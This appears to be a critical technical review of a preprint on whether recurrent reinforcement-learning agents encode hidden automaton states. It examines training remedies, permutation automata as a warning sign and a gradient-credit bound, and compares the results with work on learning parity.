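The first version of the preprint described a planning gap as a state that was present but unused. The results on ends_with_101 contradict that description, because some agents use the state and the task still has a planning gap. In the revised version, the term means only that the probe can recover the state and the return is low.

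An agent can use the state and still do badly. For example, an agent on ends_with_101 could always pick the next symbol of the pattern, based on how much of it the latest symbols match. After a completed 101 it would pick 0, because the final 1 can also begin a new match. This agent relies on the state at every turn but ignores how many steps remain, so it often completes the pattern too early. In long episodes, it succeeds 28% of the time, compared with 42% for optimal play. Its normalized return is 0.67, well below the cut-off of 0.85. A clearer representation of the state would not help, because the agent's problem is timing.

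A failed edit also doesn't prove that the agent ignores the state. An optimal agent on ends_with_101 can pick 1, 0 and 1 on the last three steps whatever the state is, so editing the state should not change its choices. In parity, an agent may carry the state for many steps but need it only on the final turn, so an earlier edit could leave its immediate choice unchanged. An edit can also push the features into a combination that never occurs in normal play, where the network's response may be misleading.

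## Training conditions that open or close the gap

Whether a GRU learns a hidden automaton state can depend on the training setup. Allchin varied the learning algorithm, the length of training, the reward, the size of the counter and what the agent observes. Most of these experiments use one or two tasks and at most five seeds, so the large effects are more trustworthy than the small ones.

### Algorithm against credit scheme

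Before running PPO, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations for the A2C agents' failure to learn the state. The optimizer hypothesis was that A2C was too weak, so a stronger algorithm would raise both the return and the probe gap. The signal hypothesis was that the problem was the reward, which arrives only once, at the end, so a different way of sharing it among the agent's choices would change the probe gap even with the same algorithm.

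The test compared two ways of crediting choices for the reward. Broadcast credit gives every choice in a winning episode the full reward. Discounted credit multiplies the reward by 0.99 for each step between the choice and the end of the episode, so the first choice in a 32-step episode gets about 73% as much credit as the last.

Allchin also fixed the decision rule in advance. The results would support the optimizer hypothesis if PPO raised the probe gap substantially over A2C under the same credit scheme, and the signal hypothesis if discounting did so under the same algorithm. Allchin set no threshold for "substantially", and the results could have supported both hypotheses. The table gives the results for GRU agents, with means over five seeds and 95% confidence intervals. Random play has a normalized return of 0.67 on parity and 0.48 on mod_3.

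| Algorithm and credit | Parity return | Parity probe gap | mod_3 return | mod_3 probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |

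Switching from A2C to PPO raises the probe gap by 0.15 on parity and 0.19 on mod_3, averaged over the credit schemes. Discounting raises the gap by 0.04 on parity and leaves it unchanged on mod_3, averaged over the algorithms. Allchin therefore accepted the optimizer hypothesis and rejected the idea that sparse reward can't teach a network the hidden state.

On mod_3, however, discounting raised the probe gap by 0.13 under A2C and lowered it by 0.13 under PPO, so the two effects cancel out in the average. Under discounted credit, PPO's advantage over A2C was only 0.06, well within the uncertainty. The algorithm clearly mattered more on parity, but on mod_3 its effect depended on the credit scheme.

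The label "optimizer" also covers several changes. Allchin's PPO reuses batches, rescales its estimates of how good each choice was, and computes those estimates with generalized advantage estimation. Because that method divides credit among choices, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of credit assignment.

PPO did not reliably solve parity. By the earlier formula for parity, a return of 0.80 means the agents picked correctly on 70% of their final turns. Two perfect agents and three no better than random would also average 70%, and the interval for PPO with broadcast credit includes the value for random play. On mod_3, the probe gap of 0.34 is close to the 0.36 that Allchin obtained by training agents to predict the true state.

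### Five times more training

To test whether A2C needed more training, Allchin ran it for 30,000 updates instead of 6,000, with ten seeds per task. On mod_3, the return rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. PPO achieved about the same with broadcast credit and a fifth as many episodes. A researcher who stopped A2C at 6,000 updates would have recorded a perception gap that more training removes. Any finding of a perception gap therefore applies to a particular training budget as well as to a task and an algorithm.

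The extra training made no difference on parity, where the return stayed at 0.67, the random-play value, and the probe gap stayed at 0.02 through all 30,000 updates. Parity has fewer states than mod_3, so the number of states can't explain why it was harder for A2C. Allchin proposes instead that random draws later in the episode erase the effect of the agent's earlier picks on its reward, and on parity a single draw is enough to do this.

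### Rewarding progress at each step

Reward shaping gives the agent feedback before the episode ends. After each step, Allchin's version adds a bonus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(q_{t+1}) - \Phi(q_t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the optimal value of a state and $\gamma$ is the discount. For example, a mod_3 agent at remainder 1 with two steps left has a 0.56 chance of winning under optimal play. Picking a 1 takes it to remainder 0, where the chance is 0.75, so the bonus is about 0.19 if one ignores the discount. Picking a 0 takes it to remainder 2, from which it can no longer win, so it loses 0.56. The agent learns immediately which pick was better.

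With shaping, over five seeds, the probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod_3. Training on the true state gave gaps of 0.28 and 0.36. A GRU can therefore learn these states from reward when the reward is informative enough.

The parity result is harder to explain than the one for mod_3. Even and Odd have the same optimal value until the last symbol, so a bonus based on that value would add no guidance before the final step. Allchin's formula doesn't specify how the number of remaining steps enters $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ were higher for Even than for Odd throughout the episode, each bonus would show whether the parity had just changed and in which direction, which would be close to giving the agent the state labels.

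### Larger counters

To test how well PPO works with more states, Allchin compared it with agents trained on a privileged auxiliary loss. These agents have an extra output layer that predicts the true state from the features the policy uses. Training adds the prediction error to the usual loss, which pushes the GRU to encode the state. Dividing the PPO agents' probe gap by the privileged agents' probe gap gives the fraction of the privileged gap that agents reach when trained on reward alone.

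That share is 0.99 on mod_3, about one half on mod_5 (from probe gaps of 0.24 and 0.47), and 0.31 on mod_11. PPO achieves most of the reference on mod_2 as well. The privileged loss barely changes return for the smallest counters but raises it substantially for the larger ones.

The decline is uneven. On mined_div7, which uses the same automaton as mod_7, PPO agents had a probe gap of 0.30, higher than on mod_5. Returns are uneven too, with the mod_9 agents scoring higher than the mod_7 agents. The difference is larger after adjusting for random play, which earns less on mod_9. The next table gives success rates for 32-step episodes.

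| Counter | Success rate of random play | Best success rate | Random-play value |
|---|---|---|---|
| mod_3 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| mod_5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| mod_7 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| mod_9 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| mod_11 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

A larger counter has more states to learn, but it also rewards an untrained agent less often. Random play wins one episode in eleven on mod_11 and one in three on mod_3. Agents had the same training budget on every counter, so longer training might narrow the gap on mod_11, as it did for A2C on mod_3.

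The shares may also make PPO look better than it is. The privileged agents play better on the larger counters, so they probably spend more time at remainder 0, which would lower their maximum possible probe gap. PPO's smaller probe gap would then be a larger share of the reference.

### Predicting observations instead of states

A privileged loss needs the true state at every training step. Allchin also tested label-free losses, which train the network to predict something the agent will observe anyway.

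One loss trains the network to predict the symbol emitted at the current step from the features that choose the agent's action. On parity and mod_3, this loss did not help and sometimes lowered the return. About half of the symbols are drawn uniformly at random, so no network can predict them. The rest are chosen by the agent, and the network can predict those from its policy whether or not it tracks the state.

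The other loss trains the network to predict symbols from an extra observation channel, which shows one symbol at every step. With probability $\beta$, the symbol identifies the state the automaton has just entered. Otherwise it is drawn at random from the same set of symbols, and nothing marks it as noise. The channel therefore carries no information about the state when $\beta = 0$ and identifies it at every step when $\beta = 1$.

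At $\beta = 0.1$, a single symbol is weak evidence. If the mod_5 channel has one symbol for each remainder, it shows the correct one 28% of the time (10% by design and 18% by chance) and each wrong one 18% of the time. Each symbol carries about 0.03 bits of information about the state, or at most half a bit over an 18-step episode. That is less than the reward can supply, but the channel gives evidence about the current state at every step, not only about the final outcome.

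### Remedies tested on mod_5

Allchin tested the channel and a hold action on mod_5 with GRU agents trained by PPO. The values below are means and standard deviations across seeds.

| Condition | Seeds | Return | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mod_5 | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |
| Hold action added | 3 | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| Channel at β = 0, with prediction loss | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
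| Channel at β = 0.1, without prediction loss | 5 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| Channel at β = 0.1, with prediction loss | 5 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |

The loss had no effect when there was only noise to predict. With $\beta = 0.1$, it raised the probe gap to the level reached with the privileged loss, but most of the improvement came from the observations. They account for about 0.40 of the 0.43 rise in return over the pure-noise condition, and 0.24 of the 0.33 rise in probe gap. An agent that copied the latest channel symbol would identify the remainder correctly only 28% of the time, so the networks must have combined the channel with what they had learned about the counter.

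The prediction loss helped more on long episodes, raising the return from 0.61 to 0.80 at 65 to 128 steps. The spread between seeds on these episodes also grew, from 0.03 to 0.14, so some agents benefited much more than others. Allchin's claim that the loss reduces variation between seeds is true of returns on episodes of ordinary length, but not of returns on these long ones.

Allchin tested no value of $\beta$ between 0 and 0.1, so a rarer signal might also have been enough. The panel also does not show whether the trained agents could track the remainder by counting on their own or still depended on the channel. Replacing the channel's symbols with noise at test time would distinguish these two possibilities.

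The hold action nearly doubled the return, but its effect on the probe gap is uncertain. The gap rose from 0.17 to 0.27 in the panel, but it was already 0.24 in the earlier five-seed experiment on ordinary mod_5. The largest possible gap is also smaller for agents that keep the counter at 0 more often, so recovery may have improved more than the probe gap indicates.

Adding the hold changes the environment as well as the agent's options. An agent at remainder 0 could already stay there by picking a 0, and the hold lets it wait at any remainder. But the environment now also draws the hold a third of the time, and those random steps are harmless. The best achievable success rate rises from about 0.55 to 0.62. Normalized return corrects for the higher optimum, but some of the improvement may still come from the counter being easier to learn in a less disruptive environment.

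The panel covers a single task, with three to five seeds per condition. Allchin also reports that both the privileged loss and the channel loss at $\beta = 1$ brought the return to the optimum on mined_div7. That is a less demanding test of the channel, because an agent that sees the state at every step does not need to track it.

### What each remedy requires

More training and a stronger algorithm require only the original reward. The other remedies require access to the hidden state or a change to the task.

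| Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | the true state and the optimal value of each state during training |
| Privileged auxiliary loss | the true state at every training step |
| Observation channel | an environment that sometimes reports its state |
| Label-free loss on that channel | the same reports, but no separate state labels |
| Hold action | an action that leaves the state unchanged |

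Allchin treats the privileged loss as an upper bound, not a method for deployment. A developer with a simulator could still use it, because the agent doesn't need state labels after training. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, training an agent to predict a short text about its own position, inventory, goals and progress. They tested the method on 60 grid-world tasks with sparse rewards and report that it solved complex environments where standard reinforcement learning failed outright. The method needs no human labels, but it is still privileged in Allchin's sense because the environment's rules generate the text.

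The observation channel is easier to imagine in deployed software, which could return a status message or an account balance after some steps. Allchin's experiment generates these reports from the true state, so some part of the environment needs access to that state, even though the training algorithm does not.

Label-free prediction losses are already used on larger tasks. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), for example, combines next-observation prediction with two other auxiliary losses. But *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) tested a loss that trains a network to predict its own future features, and found it crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The proposed explanation is that the extra objective preserves information when reward is uninformative but can interfere with learning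 when reward is sufficient. Allchin's results are compatible with this, since predicting the channel helped on mod_5 and predicting emitted symbols sometimes lowered the return on easier tasks.

### Learning state from printed variables

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) also bears on how often a network needs to see the state. It turns permutation tracking into Python sessions that rearrange the values of several variables and occasionally print one of them. The network trains by predicting the next piece of text, so it can predict a printed value correctly only if it has followed the rearrangements.

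The prints serve as both observations and prediction targets, much like Allchin's channel combined with the label-free loss. The prints are always correct, whereas Allchin's channel mixes informative symbols with noise that the agents can't tell apart from them. Each print also reveals only part of the arrangement. The network receives no reward and chooses no actions, so the experiment tests how the density of state information affects learning, separately from the problem of control.

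Siems and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell rapidly as the spacing between reveals grew from one command to four. When each command could rearrange all five, the model did not learn the task. Liu and colleagues' transformers had similar difficulty when state labels became sparse.

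Siems and colleagues then trained three networks from scratch on the harder version. Training began with sessions of 8 commands and a reveal after every command, and moved up over three further stages to 64 commands with a reveal after every eighth. A version of the recurrent network DeltaNet learned to track the variables in all five seeds. It still tracked them in sessions of 128 commands with reveals 16 commands apart, twice the maximum length and spacing used in training. A transformer and a more restricted DeltaNet failed to learn the task reliably.

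The two DeltaNets differ in how they can update their memory. Each update multiplies the memory by a matrix of the form $I - \beta kk^{\top}$, where $k$ is a vector of length 1 and this $\beta$ is unrelated to Allchin's channel. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the matrix is

$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two stored values. The restricted version keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so it can't make this swap in a single update. In the successful network, one component in layer 12 consistently used values near 2. Restricting that component sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any of the others in the layer had no effect.

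How often a network must see the state therefore depends on its architecture. Allchin succeeded at $\beta = 0.1$ with a GRU, but a transformer might need the channel to be informative much more often.

Occasional reveals may also be insufficient if the agent can't see every transition. In Allchin's tasks it sees every symbol, but a real program may branch on a random number or the result of an outside call, so the network has to track a probability for each possible state. Siems and colleagues show that this is difficult for recurrent networks with linear updates. When a reveal rules out states that held half of the probability, the remaining values have to be doubled to add up to 1 again, and a linear update can't do this for every possible set of probabilities. If uncertain steps and partial reveals keep alternating, the stored values halve each time until they are smaller than the rounding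 error. A reveal of the complete state resets the memory and stops the decay.

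## Permutation automata as a warning before training

State labels, status reports and longer training all require extra resources, so a developer would like to know in advance which tasks are likely to need them. Allchin proposes a check that uses only the automaton's transition table. If no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, the automaton is a permutation automaton, and agents trained on reward alone will probably fail to encode its state.

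### Symbols that rearrange states and symbols that merge them

Parity and mod_2 both have two states and two symbols, but their transition tables differ in the way that matters here.

| Parity: current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

| mod_2: current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| last bit 0 | last bit 0 | last bit 1 |
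| last bit 1 | last bit 0 | last bit 1 |

One applies the check by reading down each symbol's column. In the parity table, each column contains Even once and Odd once, so each symbol only rearranges, or permutes, the states. In the mod_2 table, each column contains one state twice, so each symbol merges the two states into one.

A merge makes part of the past irrelevant. In mod_2, the latest symbol alone determines the state, so a network needs only that symbol. Parity has no merges, so if two copies of the automaton start in Even and Odd and read the same string, they end in different states, however long the string is. Every earlier symbol still matters, and the network has to keep a running count.

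The number of states alone doesn't determine how hard a task is. Parity, which has two states, is harder for Allchin's agents than no_three_zeros, which has four. Nine of the fifteen curated tasks are permutation automata: parity, the five counters with odd k, workflow_reconcile and the two mined automata.

An automaton that merges some states may still require a long memory. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) includes a task called EVEN PAIRS, which an agent can solve by comparing the first character of a string with the last. The task's automaton merges states that differ only in the previous character, so it is not a permutation automaton, yet the agent still has to remember the first character until the end. Checking for a permutation automaton therefore identifies tasks in which the agent can't forget anything, but it doesn't show that other tasks are easy.

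### The test on 153 random automata

Allchin found the pattern in the curated tasks and tested it on the 153 random automata, which have three to seven states and two or three symbols. The first batch had 33 automata, and the second, generated from a separate random seed, had 120. As with the curated tasks, Allchin kept only automata on which the best possible play beats random play. Allchin computed the permutation property before any training, then trained five GRU agents on each automaton with PPO.

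Permutation automata are rare among random tables. With three states, a symbol's column can be filled in 27 ways, only 6 of which are permutations, so both columns of a two-symbol automaton are permutations about 5% of the time. With seven states, the figure is about 0.004%. Allchin therefore sampled permutation automata separately and grouped them by "control leverage", a measure of how much a well-informed agent can influence the outcome.

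| Group | Automata | Perception gaps | Share with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, low leverage | 65 | 56 | 86% |
| Permutation, high leverage | 38 | 30 | 79% |
| Not permutation | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Perception gaps occur in 86 of the 103 permutation automata, compared with 20 of the other 50. The odds of a gap are about 5 to 1 for permutation automata and 2 to 3 for the rest, an odds ratio of 7.6 (95% confidence interval roughly 3.5 to 16). The contrast is larger with random-play probes, at 93 of 103 against 19 of 50.

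In both batches, gaps were more common among permutation automata than among the others. In the first batch, 19 of 23 permutation automata and 5 of 10 others had gaps. In the second, the counts were 67 of 80 and 15 of 40. Allchin also trained LSTM agents on the first batch, and 22 of the 24 automata that had gaps with the GRU also had gaps with the LSTM.

Allchin reports that 83% of permutation automata have gaps (a precision of 0.83) and that 81% of gaps occur in permutation automata (a recall of 0.81). The precision is less impressive than it sounds, because 106 of the 153 automata, or 69%, have gaps. A rule that flagged every automaton would have a precision of 0.69 and would miss no gaps.

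That base rate depends on how the tasks were sampled. Low-leverage permutation automata make up about two-fifths of the sample but only about 1% of random automata that pass the filter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 random tasks were permutation automata, and that gaps were as common in each class as in Allchin's sample. About 17 of those 20 would have gaps, and so would about 392 of the other 980. A permutation automaton would then be twice as likely as a typical task to have a gap, so the warning would be more informative than it looks in the sample, but it would catch only about 4% of all gaps.

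Most gaps in such a population would thus be of a kind that Allchin can't yet predict. Allchin tried structural properties including how many steps it takes to get between states, how far strings can merge the states, and how quickly random symbols mix them. None of them separates the 20 non-permutation automata with gaps from the 30 without. Allchin describes the 20 as a mixture of reward shortcuts, in which agents do well without an encoding that the probes can read, and failures of optimization. Only 2 of all 106 gaps come with a normalized return of 0.85 or more, so agents must have failed to do the task well on nearly all of the 20.

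The difference between the two classes may also overstate the effect on learning. In many automata that merge states, the last few symbols determine the state, so a probe might recover it even from an untrained GRU.

### Control leverage

Seventeen permutation automata in the sample have no gap, and PPO agents learn mod_3 well, so the permutation property doesn't guarantee failure. Allchin expected control leverage to identify the exceptions. It is defined as

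$$L = \frac{V_{\text{opt}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{random}}},$$

where $V_{\text{opt}}$ is the best success rate under partial control, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the success rate of random play, and $V_{\text{full}}$ is the best success rate when the agent picks every symbol. For parity, these are 0.75, 0.50 and 1, so $L = 0.25/0.50 = 0.50$. An agent that knows the state and controls half the steps can achieve half of the improvement available with full control.

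On the curated tasks, leverage seemed to distinguish the hard permutation automata from the others. The first version of the preprint defined a task as hard if a privileged auxiliary loss raised its normalized return by at least 0.20. Seven of the nine permutation automata were hard, and all seven had leverage of 0.50 or less. The other two, workflow_reconcile and mod_3, had leverage of 0.52 and 0.54. Allchin therefore proposed a two-part rule that predicted a task would be hard if it was a permutation automaton and had low leverage.

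The rule did not work on the random automata. Agents had gaps on 30 of the 38 high-leverage permutation automata, which the rule classed as easy. The share with gaps was 7 percentage points higher in the low-leverage group, but with groups of this size that difference could easily be due to chance. Requiring low leverage as well as the permutation property raised precision from 0.83 to 0.86 and lowered recall from 0.81 to 0.53.

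The original threshold had little support because it was based on only nine permutation automata and fell in a gap of 0.02 between the hard and easy tasks. Leverage also measures how much an agent could achieve if it knew the state, not how easily it could learn to track that state. Parity and mod_2 both have a leverage of 0.50, although parity requires the whole history and mod_2 requires no memory. The task ends_with_1000 has the lowest leverage in the curated suite, 0.27, and the probe reads its state easily.

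The revised version uses leverage only as a rough guide to how severe the problem is among permutation automata. The first version reported the evidence for this use, a rank correlation of −0.83 between leverage and the benefit of the privileged loss on seven hand-designed permutation tasks.

### Why early choices earn little credit

Allchin explains the pattern through the policy gradient, which A2C and PPO estimate to improve a policy. In its simplest form, the gradient makes every choice in a winning episode more likely. If a choice has no effect on the chance of winning, it occurs equally often in wins and losses that are otherwise alike, and the adjustments cancel out on average. The agent therefore learns about a choice from the gradient only to the extent that the choice affects the outcome.

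On a permutation automaton, later random draws can erase that effect. On parity a single draw is enough, unless the agent responds to it.

For other permutation automata, the effect of the agent's choice fades gradually. The choice matters only if the chance of ending in an accepting state varies between the states the automaton could be in after it. These chances can be calculated backward from the end of the episode. A step on which the agent picks a fixed symbol rearranges them without changing their variation. A random step replaces each chance with an average over the possible next states, which reduces the variation.

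Allchin turns this argument into a bound. If the agent controls a step and $s$ steps follow it, that step's expected contribution to the gradient is at most

$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\bigl(c + (1-c)\sigma\bigr)^s.$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on how strongly a single choice can push the network's weights, $|Q|$ is the number of states, and $c$ is the control probability. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the variation that can survive one random symbol. On each later step, the agent has control with probability $c$, in which case the variation may survive in full. Otherwise, at most a fraction $\sigma$ of it survives.

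For parity, $\sigma = 0$, so with $c = 0.5$ the bound halves with every additional step and is about $0.0014B$ when ten steps remain. For mod_5, $\sigma$ is about 0.81, so each additional step multiplies the bound by 0.90. The bound is $0.82B$ when ten steps remain and $0.11B$ when thirty remain.

The argument assumes that the only reward comes at the end, that the automaton is a permutation automaton with $\sigma < 1$, and that the policy is close to one that ignores what it has seen. The last assumption is reasonable at the start of training but not afterwards. In the parity task, an agent that has seen the environment draw a 1 can play a 1 on a later turn. The two flips cancel, so the agent's earlier choice counts again. To do this, the agent has to remember one recent symbol, not the parity.

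The first version of the preprint claimed that the decay occurs for any policy that responds to the observed string, but the cancelling trick is a counterexample. The revised version limits the bound to policies near the starting point and describes the problem as a local bottleneck rather than proof that learning is impossible. Allchin also points out that the gradient from late choices can still change the recurrent weights, which the network uses at every step.

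Automata that merge states can avoid the decay. In no_three_zeros, an automaton that has read three 0s in a row can never accept, so with 16 random symbols still to come, its chance of success is 0, compared with about 0.30 from the start state. In workflow_api, the difference between an accepting path and a failed one never fades. A hold action makes late corrections easier, although random steps still reduce the variation. On mod_5, the hold action raises leverage from 0.43 to 0.52 and improves return.

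### What the bound leaves unexplained

Optimal play on parity requires the right choice only on the final step, as the backward induction showed. At that step $s = 0$, so the factor that shrinks with distance equals 1 and the bound gives no attenuation. The bound shrinks fastest on parity, which should make parity the clearest case for the credit argument, but the shrinkage affects only the earlier picks, which rightly receive no credit. The bound therefore can't explain why agents get the final choice wrong, though Allchin does not draw this conclusion.

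*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines two quantities that help show where the difficulty lies. A policy's memory length is the number of recent steps on which its choices depend. A task's credit assignment length is the largest number of steps it can take for the best action to begin earning more than the alternatives. For an optimal parity agent, the memory length is the whole episode and the credit assignment length is 1. Ni and colleagues found the same combination of long memory and short credit assignment in several existing memory benchmarks and built a maze to isolate it.

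By these definitions, parity is purely a memory problem, but a demanding one because the agent must combine every symbol rather than recall one. On mod_3, an early pick can slightly change the best achievable chance of success, so the credit assignment length is nearly the whole episode. Credit assignment is therefore a more relevant explanation for the larger counters than for parity.

A second comparison, also absent from the preprint, tests the argument on those counters. For a mod_k counter with odd k, $\sigma$ equals $\cos(\pi/k)$, which approaches 1 as k grows, so the bound becomes looser on larger counters. PPO agents, meanwhile, encode less of the state as k grows, from 0.99 of the privileged probe gap on mod_3 to 0.31 on mod_11. The table gives the values for $c = 0.5$, and its last column shows how many steps must follow a choice before the bound falls below $B$. Until then the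 bound is uninformative, because the reward never exceeds 1 and so a choice can't contribute more than $B$.

| Task | σ | Factor per step | Steps before the bound falls below B |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| mod_3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 |
| mod_5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 9 |
| mod_7 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 20 |
| mod_9 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 36 |
| mod_11 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 59 |

Training episodes have at most 32 steps. On mod_9 and mod_11, the bound therefore says nothing about any choice the agent makes during training.

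The true effect can be small even when the upper bound is loose. Allchin also calculated the exact effect for random play, measured as the largest difference in the chance of acceptance between any two states. On the counters it is 0.50 after one random symbol, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three. The sequence is the same for every odd k. After $r$ random bits, a remainder $q$ becomes $2^r q + U$ modulo k, where $U$ is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $2^r - 1$. The number of values of $U$ that give remainder 0 is one of two consecutive integers, depending on $q$, so the largest difference is exactly $1/2^r$.

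Early choices lose their influence quickly on these counters, as Allchin argues, but under random play they lose it at the same rate on mod_3 and mod_11. This rate therefore can't explain why agents do so much worse on mod_11. One likely contributor is how often the agent can still win on its final turn. On a counter with odd k, it can do so only from remainder 0, by picking a 0, or from remainder $(k-1)/2$, by picking a 1. Under random play, the agent is in one of these two positions on about two-thirds of its final turns on mod_3, but on less than a fifth on mod_11.

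### Gradient training on parity

Research on supervised learning offers another explanation for the difficulty of parity. If the bits of a string are random, a network that ignores even one of them can only guess whether the number of 1s is even, so partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy. On mod_3, by contrast, an agent that has missed one random bit can still rule out one of the three remainders. This difference may partly explain why a longer A2C run solved mod_3 but left parity at the level of random play.

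Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied a version in which the label is the parity of an unknown subset of $d$ bits, chosen at random from the $2^d$ possible subsets. They proved that the variation in the gradient from one subset to another is at most proportional to $1/2^d$. The gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever subset is correct, so following it reveals almost nothing about the answer. In their experiment with around 30 bits, a network with one hidden layer did no better than guessing, although it was large enough to represent every such parity.

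Training can fail even when bad local minima aren't the cause. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree-shaped tensor networks, which compute parity by combining bits in pairs. It proves that no spurious minima of the kind it considers obstruct learning parity in these networks, even though gradient descent can't learn the class of parities in a polynomial number of steps.

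These hardness results concern an unknown subset of bits, but Allchin's agents always face the parity of the whole string. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses that case for networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random noise added to each update. For any large enough fixed parity, including that of the whole string, the gradient is exponentially small for nearly all weights, so training resembles a random walk and takes exponentially many steps to make progress.

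The theorem applies to networks that receive the whole string at once, so it does not cover Allchin's agents. Its conditions also require strings of more than a thousand bits when the noise has variance 1 and the network is just wide enough to represent the parity, whereas Allchin's training episodes have at most 32 symbols.

Recurrent networks have an advantage on parity because they apply the same update at every step, so a rule learned on short strings can work on long ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that an LSTM can solve parity for the whole string. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) presents the broader conclusion that no neural network can learn parity by gradient methods once the strings are moderately long. This is too strong if it includes recurrent networks.

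The best evidence against this warning comes from van Rossem and Saxe's *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025). They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on every binary string of up to 10 symbols, each labeled with its parity. The network then handled strings of up to 10,000 symbols, though only some such networks generalize this way.

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network after each pass through the training data. At first, the network gave each string its own internal state, so the automaton was a large tree that in effect memorized the answers. Once the training error reached zero, the network began to represent different strings by the same internal state, until the automaton became finite and the network generalized to all lengths at once. For all 103,460 pairs of strings whose states merged, adding the same continuation to both strings always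 gave them the same correct answer.

The theory behind this result requires enough training data and small initial weights. When two strings have the same correct answers, moving one string's internal state toward the other's can reduce the network's error, and gradient descent sometimes does this. Allchin's agents get much less information from training. Every string in van Rossem and Saxe's training set has a correct label, starting with the shortest, whereas a parity agent learns only whether an episode ended well, and in half of its episodes the environment made the deciding choice. Only 1 in 29 episodes is of the shortest kind, in which the agent has at most three earlier symbols to combine.

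Agents trained on reward can still learn the parity state in some settings. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, on tasks built from formal languages. On the parity task, the internal states of an LSTM and a linear recurrent network corresponded accurately to the automaton's states, while those of a transformer did not. The permutation property therefore makes a perception gap likely under Allchin's training conditions, but agents trained under other conditions can learn a permutation automaton's state from reward.

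Intermediate feedback also makes parity easier to learn. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small pictures of lines and asked whether the number sloping a particular way was odd or even. One version learned only from the final answer, while the other also received the correct slope for each picture. When there were enough pictures in each example, the first made no progress in 20,000 training steps, and the second learned the task in 2,500. The gradients from the final answer alone were noisier and less informative. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) similarly breaks one large parity into a hierarchy of small ones, so that the network can learn from the intermediate results.

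A privileged auxiliary loss plays the same role for a GRU agent by supplying the running parity at every step. This account fits parity better than the credit bound does because it concerns what the network must compute before its final choice. This is still an analogy, since none of these proofs covers a GRU that learns from reward.

### Checksum rules and process logs

Random transition tables may not resemble the procedures that software agents follow, so Allchin also looked for automata in existing rules and records, starting with the checksum and divisibility rules. The RPNI algorithm reconstructed the two automata from labeled examples. It builds a tree containing every example, then merges states as long as the result still classifies the examples correctly.

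Both reconstructed automata are permutation automata. In the barcode checksum, each digit adds a fixed amount to the remainder and switches the multiplier, and both changes are reversible. The test for divisibility by 7 uses the same automaton as mod_7, a counter with odd k.

PPO agents trained on the checksum task have a clear perception gap and do no better than random play. On divisibility by 7, agents learn part of the state and reach a normalized return of about 0.65, with large differences between seeds. Allchin selected such rules because they were likely to be hard, so they show that permutation automata occur in everyday software but not how often they occur.

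Allchin extracted automata from seven public event logs: two of loan applications and one each of purchase orders, sepsis treatment, building permits, hospital billing and traffic fines. None of the seven is a permutation automaton, and PPO agents learned all of them without a perception gap. Five reduced to two-state automata in which some event permanently settles the outcome, so an agent only has to remember whether that event has happened.

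Seven successes don't rule out a substantial failure rate. Even if the logs were a random sample of office procedures, a true gap rate of 35% would produce seven successes about one time in twenty. But the logs are a convenience sample of published records, and most of the extracted automata are smaller than any of the 153 random ones. A two-state summary of a loan application may omit the kind of detail, such as a running balance, that an agent would find hard to track.

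The logs also can't test the warning that permutation automata usually have gaps, because no log produced a permutation automaton. A better test would start from procedures that accumulate something, such as account reconciliation or stock counts, and record how often their automata pass the permutation check before training.

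## Language models and other kinds of agent

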